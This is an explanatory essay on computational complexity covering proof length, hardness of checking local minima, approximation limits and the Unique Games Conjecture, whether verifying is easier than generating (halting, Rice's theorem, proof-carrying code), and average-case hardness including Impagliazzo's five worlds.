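In 1985 Armin Haken showed that resolution proofs need exponentially many steps to refute formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one per hole. Some stronger proof systems have short proofs for these formulas. But if NP ≠ coNP, every system whose proofs a machine can check in polynomial time lacks short proofs for some family of unsatisfiable formulas.

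In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced an extreme example. They asked whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This translates into 3-SAT, with one variable per number and two clauses per triple. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause says that at least one of the numbers is red and the other that at least one is blue. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a certificate takes less than a kilobyte, at one bit per number, but no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. A cluster with 800 processor cores needed about two days to prove this, and the proof took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much space as the colouring. They also released a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone could reconstruct the full proof.

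The proof is quick to check relative to its length, but it is enormously long. Its advantage is that readers can rely on the result without trusting the program that found the proof, as with the AI-written proofs in Lean.

### Checking a local minimum

Since global optimality is hard to certify, one might settle for a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. This is easy to check for a tour if a small change means replacing two links with two others. The Korean tour has about 3.4 billion pairs of links, and a computer can try them all quickly. But a point in continuous space has infinitely many neighbours, and even local optimality can then be hard to verify.

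At a local minimum of a smooth function with no limits on its variables, the slope is zero in every direction. A point with zero slope is a local minimum if the function curves upwards in every direction there, and is not one if the function curves downwards in any direction. Both cases are quick to check with standard linear algebra. The hard case is when the curvature is zero in at least one direction and negative in none, because the answer then depends on finer details of the function.

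In 1987 Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved that deciding whether a given point is not a local minimum can be NP-complete in this case. One way to see this uses the 24-dot network built from the eight-clause formula, which contains eight mutually joined dots exactly when the formula has a solution. Give each dot a variable and construct a function f as follows:

- For each dot, add 3x⁴, where x is its variable.
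- For each pair of dots that are not joined, add 6x²y².
- For each pair that are joined, subtract x²y².

When all the variables are 0, f is 0, as are its slope and curvature in every direction. If eight dots are all joined to one another, setting their variables to a small nonzero number t and the others to 0 gives f = 8 × 3t⁴ − 28t⁴ = −4t⁴, since eight dots form 28 pairs. This is negative however small t is, so the all-zero point is not a local minimum. If no eight dots are all joined, a theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that f is never negative. The all-zero point is therefore a local minimum exactly when the formula has no solution.

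Checking whether a point is a local minimum is hard even for a quadratic function if its variables have linear constraints. Murty and Kabadi showed this, and Panos Pardalos and Georg Schnitger confirmed it in 1988 with another construction. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Jeffrey Zhang later proved that finding a local minimum of such a function is hard too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a point within distance cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c, where n is the number of variables. This holds even when the constraints enclose a bounded region, where a local minimum always exists. The result doesn't contradict the argument that problems in TFNP are unlikely to be NP-complete, because TFNP requires solutions to be quick to check, and local minima are not.

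Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Engineers can easily check that the slope of the loss is close to zero, but this does not show that training has reached a minimum. They can also search for a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and finding one proves that training has not reached a minimum. However, the curvature is often zero in some directions. In many networks, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. This flat direction is harmless, but in other directions with zero curvature the loss may still decrease. The hardness theorems rule out a fast test that works for every smooth function, unless P = NP, but they concern specially constructed functions, so they do not show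 that any real network is hard to check.

### Certifying that a solution is nearly the best

An approximation algorithm guarantees a solution within some factor of the best one, usually by also producing a bound on the best possible value. For example, the vertex cover problem is to find the fewest dots in a network that include at least one end of every line. A simple method is to keep picking a line with neither end chosen and choose both ends. In a chain of four dots, it might pick the first and last lines and choose all four dots, although the middle two are enough. The picked lines never share an end, so every cover needs at least one dot for each of them. The method chooses two dots for each, so the list of picked lines is proof that its answer is at most twice the minimum.

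Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the dots into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that represents each dot as an arrow from the centre of a sphere and makes the arrows of joined dots point apart as much as possible. A random plane through the centre then divides the arrows into two groups. For a triangle, the arrows are 120 degrees apart and the plane separates each pair with probability 2/3, so the expected number of lines cut is 2, which is the best possible. The arrangement of arrows also gives an upper bound on the number of lines any division can cut, which is 2.25 for the triangle. In general, the expected cut is at least about 0.878 times this bound.

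For more than two decades, whether any fast algorithm could improve on factors like 2 and 0.878 depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, where only remainders modulo a prime p matter. With p = 5, any two of the equations x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 2 and x₁ − x₃ = 4 can hold together, but all three cannot, because the first two imply that x₁ − x₃ = 3. "Unique" means that the value of one variable in an equation determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, it is easy to find one by setting one variable in each connected group to 0 and working out the rest. But if only 99% of the equations can hold, following a chain of them soon leads through one that the best assignment violates. The conjecture states that, for large enough p, it is then NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem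 in NP) to find an assignment that satisfies even 1%.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate, on 6 October 2026. Rumours had circulated since September, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. According to Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof translates each 3-SAT formula into a system of equations. If the formula has a solution, nearly all the equations can hold at once, and if not, only a tiny fraction can. In an abstract that Aaronson posted, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, attributes the main advance to a new error-correcting code.

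The same release contains separate proofs that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed factor below 2 for vertex cover or above the Goemans–Williamson constant for Max-Cut. These build on the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a verifier can spot-check. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant factor than the two methods above. These are worst-case limits, and particular instances can be much easier, as the tour of Korean bars shows.

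Checking that an assignment satisfies 1% of the equations only requires counting. But the Unique Games theorem also implies that, unless NP = coNP, some systems in which no assignment satisfies more than 1% have no short proof that no assignment satisfies 99%. If every such system had one, the translation from 3-SAT would turn it into a short proof that the original formula has no solution, and NP would equal coNP.

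## Problems where checking is as hard as producing, or harder

Finding a shortest tour or a local minimum can be hard, and so can checking that an answer is correct. For other tasks, correct answers are easy to produce but hard, or even impossible, to check. These tasks do not contradict the conjecture that P ≠ NP, because they lie outside NP.

### The selection effect in NP

A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Finding a solution may take far longer than checking one, but it cannot be dramatically quicker, because the check is already fast. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this point in the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. P versus NP concerns only problems with easy checks, so people who think a lot about it often come to feel, mistakenly, that checking is easier in general.

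NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, but this selection explains only part of the asymmetry. The definition doesn't rule out that solutions can always be found quickly too. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore be a discovery, because it would show that finding is much harder than checking for some problems in NP.

Everyday experience may also be skewed toward work that is easy to check. A commenter under the post pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that people tend to outsource work when the results are easy to judge, so these are the cases they know best.

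Textbooks deliberately select problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, calls the ability to recognise solutions efficiently a "natural (albeit not absolute) prerequisite" for asking how hard they are to find. One of the book's exercises is to construct a problem that is easy to solve but impossible to check. Such a problem can be built from any set S for which no algorithm can decide membership. For every string x, 1 is a correct answer, and 0 is also correct if x is in S. A solver can always print 1, but a checker given the answer 0 has to decide whether x is in S.

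### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's own example, writing a program that halts, is more natural. A single line that prints "hello" is enough. Checking an answer means deciding whether a given program halts, which is Turing's halting problem.

No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. To prove this, suppose a program H could. Write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. Now run D on its own text. D halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as supposed.

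This rules out a single method for all programs without making any one program's behaviour unknowable. Still, some short programs are very hard to judge by watching them run. One example goes through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops as soon as n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 share a factor greater than 1. It does stop, but only when n reaches a certain 52-digit number, which would take about 3 × 10³⁵ years at a billion values a second. Given that number, however, anyone can use Euclid's algorithm to confirm almost instantly that the program halts.

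### The replies

One commenter compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall". However, a customer who receives the borderline pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one they cannot follow.

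Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem fine but are not. The commenter conceded that someone could hide a subtle trick in a simple-looking program, but expected that another person could usually point it out. The commenter cited a contest for C programs with deliberately hidden flaws, whose entries lay people could understand fairly easily once someone had explained the trick. This supports the claim that flaws are easy to confirm once known, but not that someone will point out every flaw to the checker.

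The same disagreement came up over software security. Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The commenter agreed about arbitrary software, but replied that a correct vulnerability report is easy to check, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Another commenter objected that fixing reported problems one at a time never shows that none are left. The two sides are describing different claims. The claim that a program can be broken has a short certificate, an input that breaks it, but the claim that no input breaks it resembles the claim that a formula has no solution, which may have no short certificate.

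A computer can generate every program that halts. It runs all programs side by side, as in Levin's universal search, and prints each one when it stops, so every halting program eventually appears on the list. The list does not solve the halting problem, because a program that has not appeared yet may run forever or may just need more time. A further commenter thought that generating every halting program would be the fair counterpart to checking every program, but mistakenly believed that it was impossible too.

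### Who chooses the program and what the check must cover

Much of the dispute disappears once we specify who chooses the program and which mistakes the verifier may make.

| Situation | Who chooses the program | What the verifier must do | Is there a method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | anyone | answer correctly for every program | no |
| The verifier may refuse | the producer | never accept a program that runs forever | yes, for example by accepting only programs without loops or calls to themselves |
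| Existing software | someone else, and no substitute is allowed | answer correctly for that program | for some programs, but no method works for all |
| Evidence required | the producer | check the evidence | yes |

The halting example depends on the requirement in the first row that the verifier accept every program that halts. The completeness requirement for NP is weaker, because the verifier need not accept every piece of evidence offered for a true claim.

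The "send it back" reply concerns the second row, where it is correct even against an adversary if the rule for accepting programs is sound. For example, no trick can make a program without loops or self-calls run forever. Wentworth's warning applies when the verifier accepts whatever looks fine, because an adversary can design a program to look that way. Rejecting programs also has a drawback if the task demands more than "write any program that halts", since every useful program may need a loop.

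When the producer uses a known, deterministic method, a verifier can rerun it and accept only the same answer. Checking in this limited sense takes hardly more computation than producing. This approach can fail if the producer makes secret random choices, as when someone multiplies two random primes and reveals only the product.

The number of correct answers also affects how hard checking is. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that if a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two. With many correct answers, a producer can pick an easy one, while the checker may have to judge borderline cases. Checking can still be easy, however, even with infinitely many correct answers, as with odd numbers, which can be recognised by their last digit.

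### Rice's theorem and program equivalence

Halting is one of many properties of programs that no algorithm can decide. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that this is true of every nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers behaviour, such as sorting every list correctly, but not features of a program's text, such as containing fewer than 100 lines.

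Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program sorts correctly. For any program P, we can write a program Q that first runs P and then sorts its input by a standard method. Q sorts correctly if P halts, and never outputs anything if P does not. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. Q is easy to write, even without knowing whether it works.

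No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they behave identically on every input, because the same Q is equivalent to the standard sorting program exactly when P halts. Equivalence is also harder to certify than halting. The record of a program's run certifies that it halts, but no system of finite certificates covers every equivalent pair of programs. No such system covers every pair that differ either, because the only difference may be that one program stops where the other runs forever.

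The programming newsletter Computer Things lists some consequences, including that there is no perfect bug finder and no perfect tool for checking that new software remains compatible with old. Tools can still work on limited classes of programs and inputs.

Engineers therefore build verifiers that may answer "don't know". *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) studies such verifiers, which take a program and an assertion about it, such as "the output never exceeds 5", and proves a version of Rice's theorem for them. If the assertions concern only what programs compute, a sound verifier can confirm every true assertion only if each assertion holds for all programs or for none.

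Cousot and colleagues also compare verifiers with analysers, which receive only the program and must produce an assertion themselves. An analyser always yields an equally powerful verifier, which runs the analyser and tests whether its result implies the proposed assertion. If there are finitely many possible assertions, any reasonable verifier also yields an equally powerful analyser, which tries them all. If there are infinitely many, there is no general way to convert a verifier into an analyser. An analyser that tries "never exceeds 0", "never exceeds 1" and so on has no way to determine when to stop and report that it has found no limit. So even among problems that no algorithm can solve completely, finding can be harder than checking if the verifier is allowed to give no answer.

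### Proofs attached to programs

Making the producer supply the evidence is a more powerful repair. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described how the core of an operating system could safely run untrusted programs if each came with a formal proof that it obeyed a published safety policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) used the same approach to let outsiders add fast machine code to a system written in a high-level language.

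Suppose the policy allows a program to read only entries 0 to 9 of a table. The program sets i to 0 and, as long as i is less than 10, reads entry i and adds 1 to i. The producer attaches the claim that i is never negative. A claim that holds on every pass through a loop is called an invariant. From the code and the invariant, the host works out what needs proving:

- At the start, i is not negative.
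- If i is not negative and is less than 10, entry i is one the program may read.
- If i is not negative, neither is i + 1.

The producer's proof of these statements covers every pass through the loop, and the host can check it line by line without running the program. If a programmer had written "as long as i is at most 10", the second statement would be false when i = 10, so no valid proof could exist. The host derives the statements itself, so the producer cannot substitute a proof of something else.

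The host needs to check each program only once and can then run it many times without further safety checks. It has to trust its own validator and safety policy, but not the producer or the tools that found the proof. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

A valid proof also guarantees only what the policy requires. Necula's example is a short program that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only permitted memory and returns an integer, but a program that always returned 0 would satisfy the same policy.

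A host that relies on easily checked proofs must reject some safe programs. For example, suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and reads forbidden memory if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never finds a contradiction and is safe. But Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so a host that accepts only proofs from these axioms will never receive a valid proof that the program is safe. More often, a proof of safety exists but the producer cannot find it.

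Another commenter on Wentworth's post noted that many websites restrict submissions in a simpler way. It can be hard to tell whether HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so these sites let users write only in a simpler format such as Markdown.

### Checking and evaluating

Solutions to a search problem may be checkable quickly, as in NP, only slowly, or not at all. *The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems* (2026) uses "decidably verifiable" search problems, whose solutions some algorithm can check, however slowly. One example is finding a winning move in chess on an n × n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that determining who can force a win takes exponential time. A player who can check whether a move wins can find a winning move, or learn that none exists, by checking every legal move. The number of legal moves grows only polynomially with n,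 so finding a winning move is at most polynomially harder than checking one, and checking cannot be fast either.

*Relative complexity of checking and evaluating* (Valiant, 1976) is an early formal treatment of how the two tasks relate for functions, which have exactly one correct value for each input. Checking a value is never much harder than evaluating the function, since a checker can compute the value and compare. Valiant asked whether every function whose values can be checked in polynomial time can also be evaluated in polynomial time. The difficulty of factoring suggests that the answer is no, since a number's prime factors, listed in increasing order, are quick to check.

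According to *The Complexity of Factors of Multivariate Polynomials* (2018), the answer to Valiant's question is "no" exactly when P ≠ UP, which is also equivalent to the existence of certain one-way functions. UP, which *Linked Fates* (2026) credits Valiant with defining, contains the NP problems that have a verifier accepting exactly one certificate for each "yes" instance. Since UP lies between P and NP, a "no" would imply P ≠ NP. The converse is unknown, because an instance of an NP problem can have more than one solution, as the seven-clause formula does.

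*The Complexity of Factors of Multivariate Polynomials* gives nearly the opposite answer for polynomials. If the degree of a polynomial φ grows polynomially and its values can be checked with polynomially many arithmetic operations and comparisons, then φ can also be evaluated, at least approximately, with polynomially many operations. Roughly, any check of whether y = φ(x) must involve a polynomial that is zero whenever the two are equal. The expression y − φ(x) is a factor of that polynomial, and low-degree factors of easily computed polynomials are easy to approximate. So if the permanent is hard even to approximate in this sense, no fast arithmetic check can confirm its value without help from a prover.

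## Hardness on typical instances

Most of the hardness results described so far concern worst cases. They do not show how common the hard instances are or whether they arise in practice.

An NP-complete problem can be easy on nearly all instances. Three-colouring, for example, is the task of colouring the dots of a network with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. If a coin flip decides whether each pair of dots is joined, a large network almost always contains four dots that are all joined to each other, which makes a three-colouring impossible. A program that colours the dots one by one, and backs up when it gets stuck, usually rules out every colouring within the first fifteen dots or so. Herbert Wilf showed in 1984 that it tries only about 197 partial colourings on average, even if the network has a million dots. This result doesn't carry over to networks that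 represent real timetables, because they are not random in this way, so a claim that a problem is easy on average is meaningful only if it specifies which instances are being averaged over.

### Problems with a distribution attached

In the 1980s Levin proposed studying distributional problems, which pair a problem with a probability distribution over its instances. The distribution normally has to be samplable, meaning that a fast randomised program can generate instances with the right probabilities. Without some such limit, a distribution could concentrate on the hardest instances, and the average case would be as bad as the worst.

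The obvious definition of "easy on average", polynomial expected running time, is flawed because squaring an algorithm's running time can make the expected time exponential, even though the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on all but one in 2ⁿ instances, and 2ⁿ steps on the rest. Its expected time is only about n + 1. On a slower machine that squares the number of steps, its expected time is more than 2ⁿ.

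Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, gives a definition that avoids this and is equivalent to Levin's. The algorithm receives an instance and a tolerance δ. It may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of instances, must never be wrong, and must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. A distributional problem is hard on average if no algorithm meets these conditions. A problem can be hard in this sense even if most instances are easy, as long as the hard ones are not too rare. A looser definition of easiness allows wrong answers on a fraction δ of instances, and Impagliazzo did not know whether the two definitions are equivalent for NP as a whole.

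### Industrial formulas and random ones

Most modern SAT solvers guess values for variables, follow the forced consequences and learn a new clause from each contradiction. On the seven-clause formula with variables a, b, c and d, a solver might guess that a is true and b is false. Clause 2 then requires d to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, so the solver adds the clause ¬a ∨ b and never tries that pair again. If a is true, b must now be true, clause 6 makes c false, and clauses 4 and 5 conflict over d, so the solver learns that a must be false. In a large formula, one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments.

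These solvers handle many formulas that come from checking circuits, software and schedules. The winner of the main track in the 2025 SAT Competition solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 winner solved 276 from a new set (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). Solvers can often solve practical problems with more than 10,000 variables, even with hundreds of thousands or millions of constraints (Fortnow, *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*).

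Failures are common too. *SAT-ACT* (2026) describes a test of the solver CaDiCaL on the 1,200 formulas from the 2023 to 2025 competitions, with and without a neural network to guide its guesses. There were 411 formulas that neither version solved. The organisers look for challenging formulas, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower.

Much smaller formulas can be too hard for the same solvers if their clauses are random. Suppose a formula has n variables and m clauses, and each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability 1/2. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. This drops below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable, and beyond that ratio few formulas have solutions. Random formulas actually switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at a lower ratio,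 about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull the average up. The hardest formulas tend to lie near this threshold. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) reports that one benchmark's hard instances have only 200 to 400 variables, and it lowers the ratio by 0.1 to generate random formulas with thousands of variables.

Typical unsatisfiable random formulas have been proved hard, but only for one family of algorithms. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, nearly all formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. The clause-learning solvers described above build resolution proofs as they run, so even perfect guesses would not make them fast.

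Nobody fully understands why industrial formulas are easier. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 766 families of formulas from hardware checking. Each formula asks whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K steps, with K ranging from 1 to 100. The solving time of the solver CaDiCaL grew linearly with K for 333 families, faster than linearly but still polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. They could not classify the other 17. Neither the ratio of clauses to variables nor two popular measures of how loosely a formula's parts are connected separated the linear families from the exponential ones.

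A newer measure, the size of the solver's summaries, did better. As the solver works through a formula, it can summarise the part it has analysed in a set of clauses and never return to that part. These summaries stayed small in the linear families and grew exponentially in the exponential ones. Scrambling an easy formula made its summaries larger and the solver slower. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one kind of engineering problem and from a solver with several of its usual features switched off.

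The competition also shows that the gap between finding and checking can disappear in practice. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the 2026 main track had to supply a certificate whether they answered satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Codel and colleagues note that checking a proof of unsatisfiability takes roughly as long as solving, although it is much faster with a proof format called LRAT. In 2025 the time limit for proof checkers was nine times the limit for solvers.

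### When the average case is as hard as the worst

For some problems, a method that solves a modest share of instances can be used to solve all of them. The simplest example is the discrete logarithm. Successive powers of 2, divided by 13 as in the earlier primality certificate, leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7 and 1, and then repeat. The discrete logarithm of 11 is 7, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 11. Computing powers is quick even with a prime of several hundred digits, but no known method recovers the exponent comparably fast on an ordinary computer.

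Suppose a program finds the logarithms of 3, 5 and 7 correctly and prints rubbish for every other number. We can still use it to find the logarithm of 11. Pick a random r from 0 to 11, multiply 11 by 2ʳ, give the program the remainder, and subtract r from its answer. Here are four possible choices:

| r | Remainder of 11 × 2ʳ | Program's answer | After subtracting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | rubbish | fails the check |
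| 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | −5, which is 7 after adding 12 |

(Adding 12 changes nothing because the powers repeat every twelve steps.) As r runs through its twelve values, the remainder takes each value from 1 to 12 once. The program therefore receives a uniformly random instance, whichever number we started from, and succeeds a quarter of the time. We can detect wrong answers by computing a power of 2 for each one. With a large prime, a program that succeeded on 1% of numbers would solve any of them after about 100 attempts on average.

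Theorists call such a problem random self-reducible. For a given prime and base, the discrete logarithm is either easy everywhere or hard almost everywhere. The argument does not establish which is true, or whether the answer is the same for different primes.

The permanent has a similar property, which Richard Lipton pointed out around 1990. For example, the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. To recover this value modulo 11, one picks a random matrix R, say with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and runs a solver on M + R, M + 2R and M + 3R. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own. Their permanents modulo 11 are 0, 4 and 0. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, and any such polynomial q satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). The formula gives −12, which is 10 modulo 11, the permanent of M.

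For an n × n matrix, the method needs n + 1 queries and a prime larger than n + 1. If the solver is wrong on fewer than one in 3(n + 1) random matrices, all n + 1 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. Later methods use error correction to handle solvers that are wrong far more often.

### Ajtai's lattice reduction

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a reduction of this kind from one problem to another. A lattice is the set of points we can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of given arrows. Finding the shortest arrow from the origin to another lattice point is easy in two dimensions but appears very hard in hundreds.

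An instance of Ajtai's random problem is a list of random columns, each with n numbers from 0 to q − 1. The task is to add and subtract some of the columns so that the total in each row is divisible by q. With q = 7, take the columns (3, 5), (1, 2), (6, 4), (2, 0), (5, 5) and (4, 1). The first, third and fifth add up to (14, 14), which is a solution. A solution had to exist because six columns have 64 subsets, and there are only 49 possible pairs of remainders when a subset's totals are divided by 7. Two subsets must therefore have the same pair, and subtracting one subset from the other gives a solution.

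Ajtai showed that anyone who can solve random instances of this problem can find fairly short arrows in every lattice. Roughly, the method is:

1. Start with n lattice arrows that point in independent directions, however long they are. They form the edges of a slanted box. Cut each edge into q equal parts, which divides the box into qⁿ cells.
2. Pick random lattice points in the box and write down which cell each one lies in, as a column of n numbers from 0 to q − 1. If the arrows are much longer than they need to be, these columns are almost uniformly random.
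3. Solve the random problem for these columns, and add and subtract the lattice points in the same way. Do the same with the corners of their cells. The corners also add up to a lattice point, since all the totals are divisible by q.
4. Subtract the second result from the first. The difference is a lattice arrow made up of small offsets within cells, so it is short if q is large enough. Use such arrows to replace the long ones, and repeat.

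The process stops when the arrows are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible ones. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, summarise how the hardness of estimating the shortest arrow's length in n dimensions depends on the factor of error allowed. Estimating it within a constant factor is NP-hard, but hardness on average follows only if the problem is hard for a factor of about n. For factors above about √(n/log n), a randomised verifier can check claims that no short arrow exists, so NP-hardness at those factors would have consequences most researchers doubt. Ajtai's reduction therefore does not show that P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness.

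### Barriers for NP-complete problems

There is evidence that the same approach cannot work for NP-complete problems. The reductions for the discrete logarithm and the permanent choose all their random queries in advance. In 1993 Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed that if an NP-complete problem had a reduction of this kind to itself, unsatisfiable formulas would have something close to short certificates.

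Suppose the reduction turns any formula of a given size into random queries, 60% of which have the answer "yes". A verifier who knows this figure can run the reduction many times on one formula, producing perhaps a million queries, and ask a prover to answer them all with a certificate for every "yes". The prover cannot fake a "yes". It could falsely answer "no", but the verifier expects about 600,000 certificates and would notice if more than a few hundred or a few thousand were missing. Most runs of the reduction therefore receive only correct answers, and the verifier learns whether the original formula is satisfiable. This would amount to NP = coNP, except that the verifier must be given the percentage of "yes" answers for each formula size.

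Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the result in 2006 to queries whose distribution depends on the formula, and to solvers for any problem in NP with any samplable distribution. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) still describes "black-box" reductions of this kind as unlikely for NP-complete problems. A black-box reduction treats the average-case solver as an oracle, so it would work even if the solver were not a program.

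Shuichi Hirahara found a way around this in 2018 for problems about compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. Hirahara proved that if NP is easy on average, a fast algorithm can estimate this length for every string x. The algorithm mixes x with random bits to make a longer string. If x has a short program, so does the longer string, and the average-case solver can distinguish it from a random string. Conversely, if the solver can distinguish the two, x must have a short program, because the solver's code and a few extra bits are enough to reconstruct x. This step requires the solver to be a fast program. If the estimation problem were NP-hard, worst-case hardness of NP would imply average-case hardness.

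In 2021 Hirahara proved a broader result about the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP with questions such as "is there a smaller circuit that agrees with this one on every input?" If the whole hierarchy is easy on average, every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on instances of n bits. This can be far faster than brute force, which can take 2^(n²) steps if the certificates have n² bits, but the goal is a polynomial-time algorithm.

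In October, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues showed in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) that reaching the goal for the hierarchy is equivalent to proving a statement about compression. The statement concerns the task of separating strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have no short program even with a longer time limit. In the easier version of the task, the longer limit is a polynomial in t, and in the harder version it is t plus a polynomial in the string's length. The statement is that a fast algorithm for the easier version yields one for the harder version when the programs may consult an oracle for any problem in the hierarchy. They also constructed a setting with an additional oracle where only the easier version is fast to solve, so no proof that works with every oracle can succeed. Impagliazzo had already ruled out such proofs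 for NP itself in *Relativized Separations of Worst-Case and Average-Case Complexities for NP*.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In the 1995 paper, Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds and illustrated them with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. Grouse must pose problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers the class can check.

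| World | What holds there | Who finds solving harder than checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | nobody |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | only people with instances that took very long to find |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | everyone, including whoever posed the problem |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | everyone except the problem's maker and anyone told in private |
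| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography exists | everyone except those who share a secret, even one agreed in public |

Some tasks could still be impractical in Heuristica. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day. But if each solution leads to a new problem that takes twice as long to solve as all the work before it, the total time triples with every problem. After ten problems, it is about 59,000 times the starting time. Designing the smallest circuit for a task could also fail, because a method for checking circuits would work on most circuits but might not work on the smallest ones, which are unusual.

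In Pessiland, Grouse can give Gauss problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot produce the answers himself. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that little separates this world from Minicrypt. They studied the problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that fits most of a set of random examples, where ℓ measures how complicated the source of the examples is. NP is hard on average exactly when estimates within a factor slightly below ℓ are hard on average, and one-way functions exist exactly when estimates within a constant multiple of ℓ are hard on average. Closing the gap between these two levels of accuracy would rule out Pessiland, though the two researchers expect this to take new ideas.

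Nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds. Most researchers think we live in Cryptomania. Impagliazzo thought so too, with some hesitation, and called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

### Optiland

Fortnow thinks that practice no longer fits any of the five. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, he described a world called Optiland, which has many of the advantages of P = NP but still has secure cryptography. His examples include machine translation, protein structure prediction and a tour of more than two million stars that is within about 0.002% of the shortest possible length. In June 2026 he wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that AI and other advances had brought us to Optiland, with most of the good implications of P = NP.

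Optiland cannot be Heuristica, because secure codes require problems that are hard on average. It is better understood as Cryptomania, or perhaps Minicrypt, with the added claim that the instances people need to solve are mostly easy. That claim fits the solvers' success on large industrial formulas, but it is hard to test because nobody has a representative sample of the problems people need to solve, and researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. The claim also allows many exceptions, such as the 411 unsolved competition formulas.

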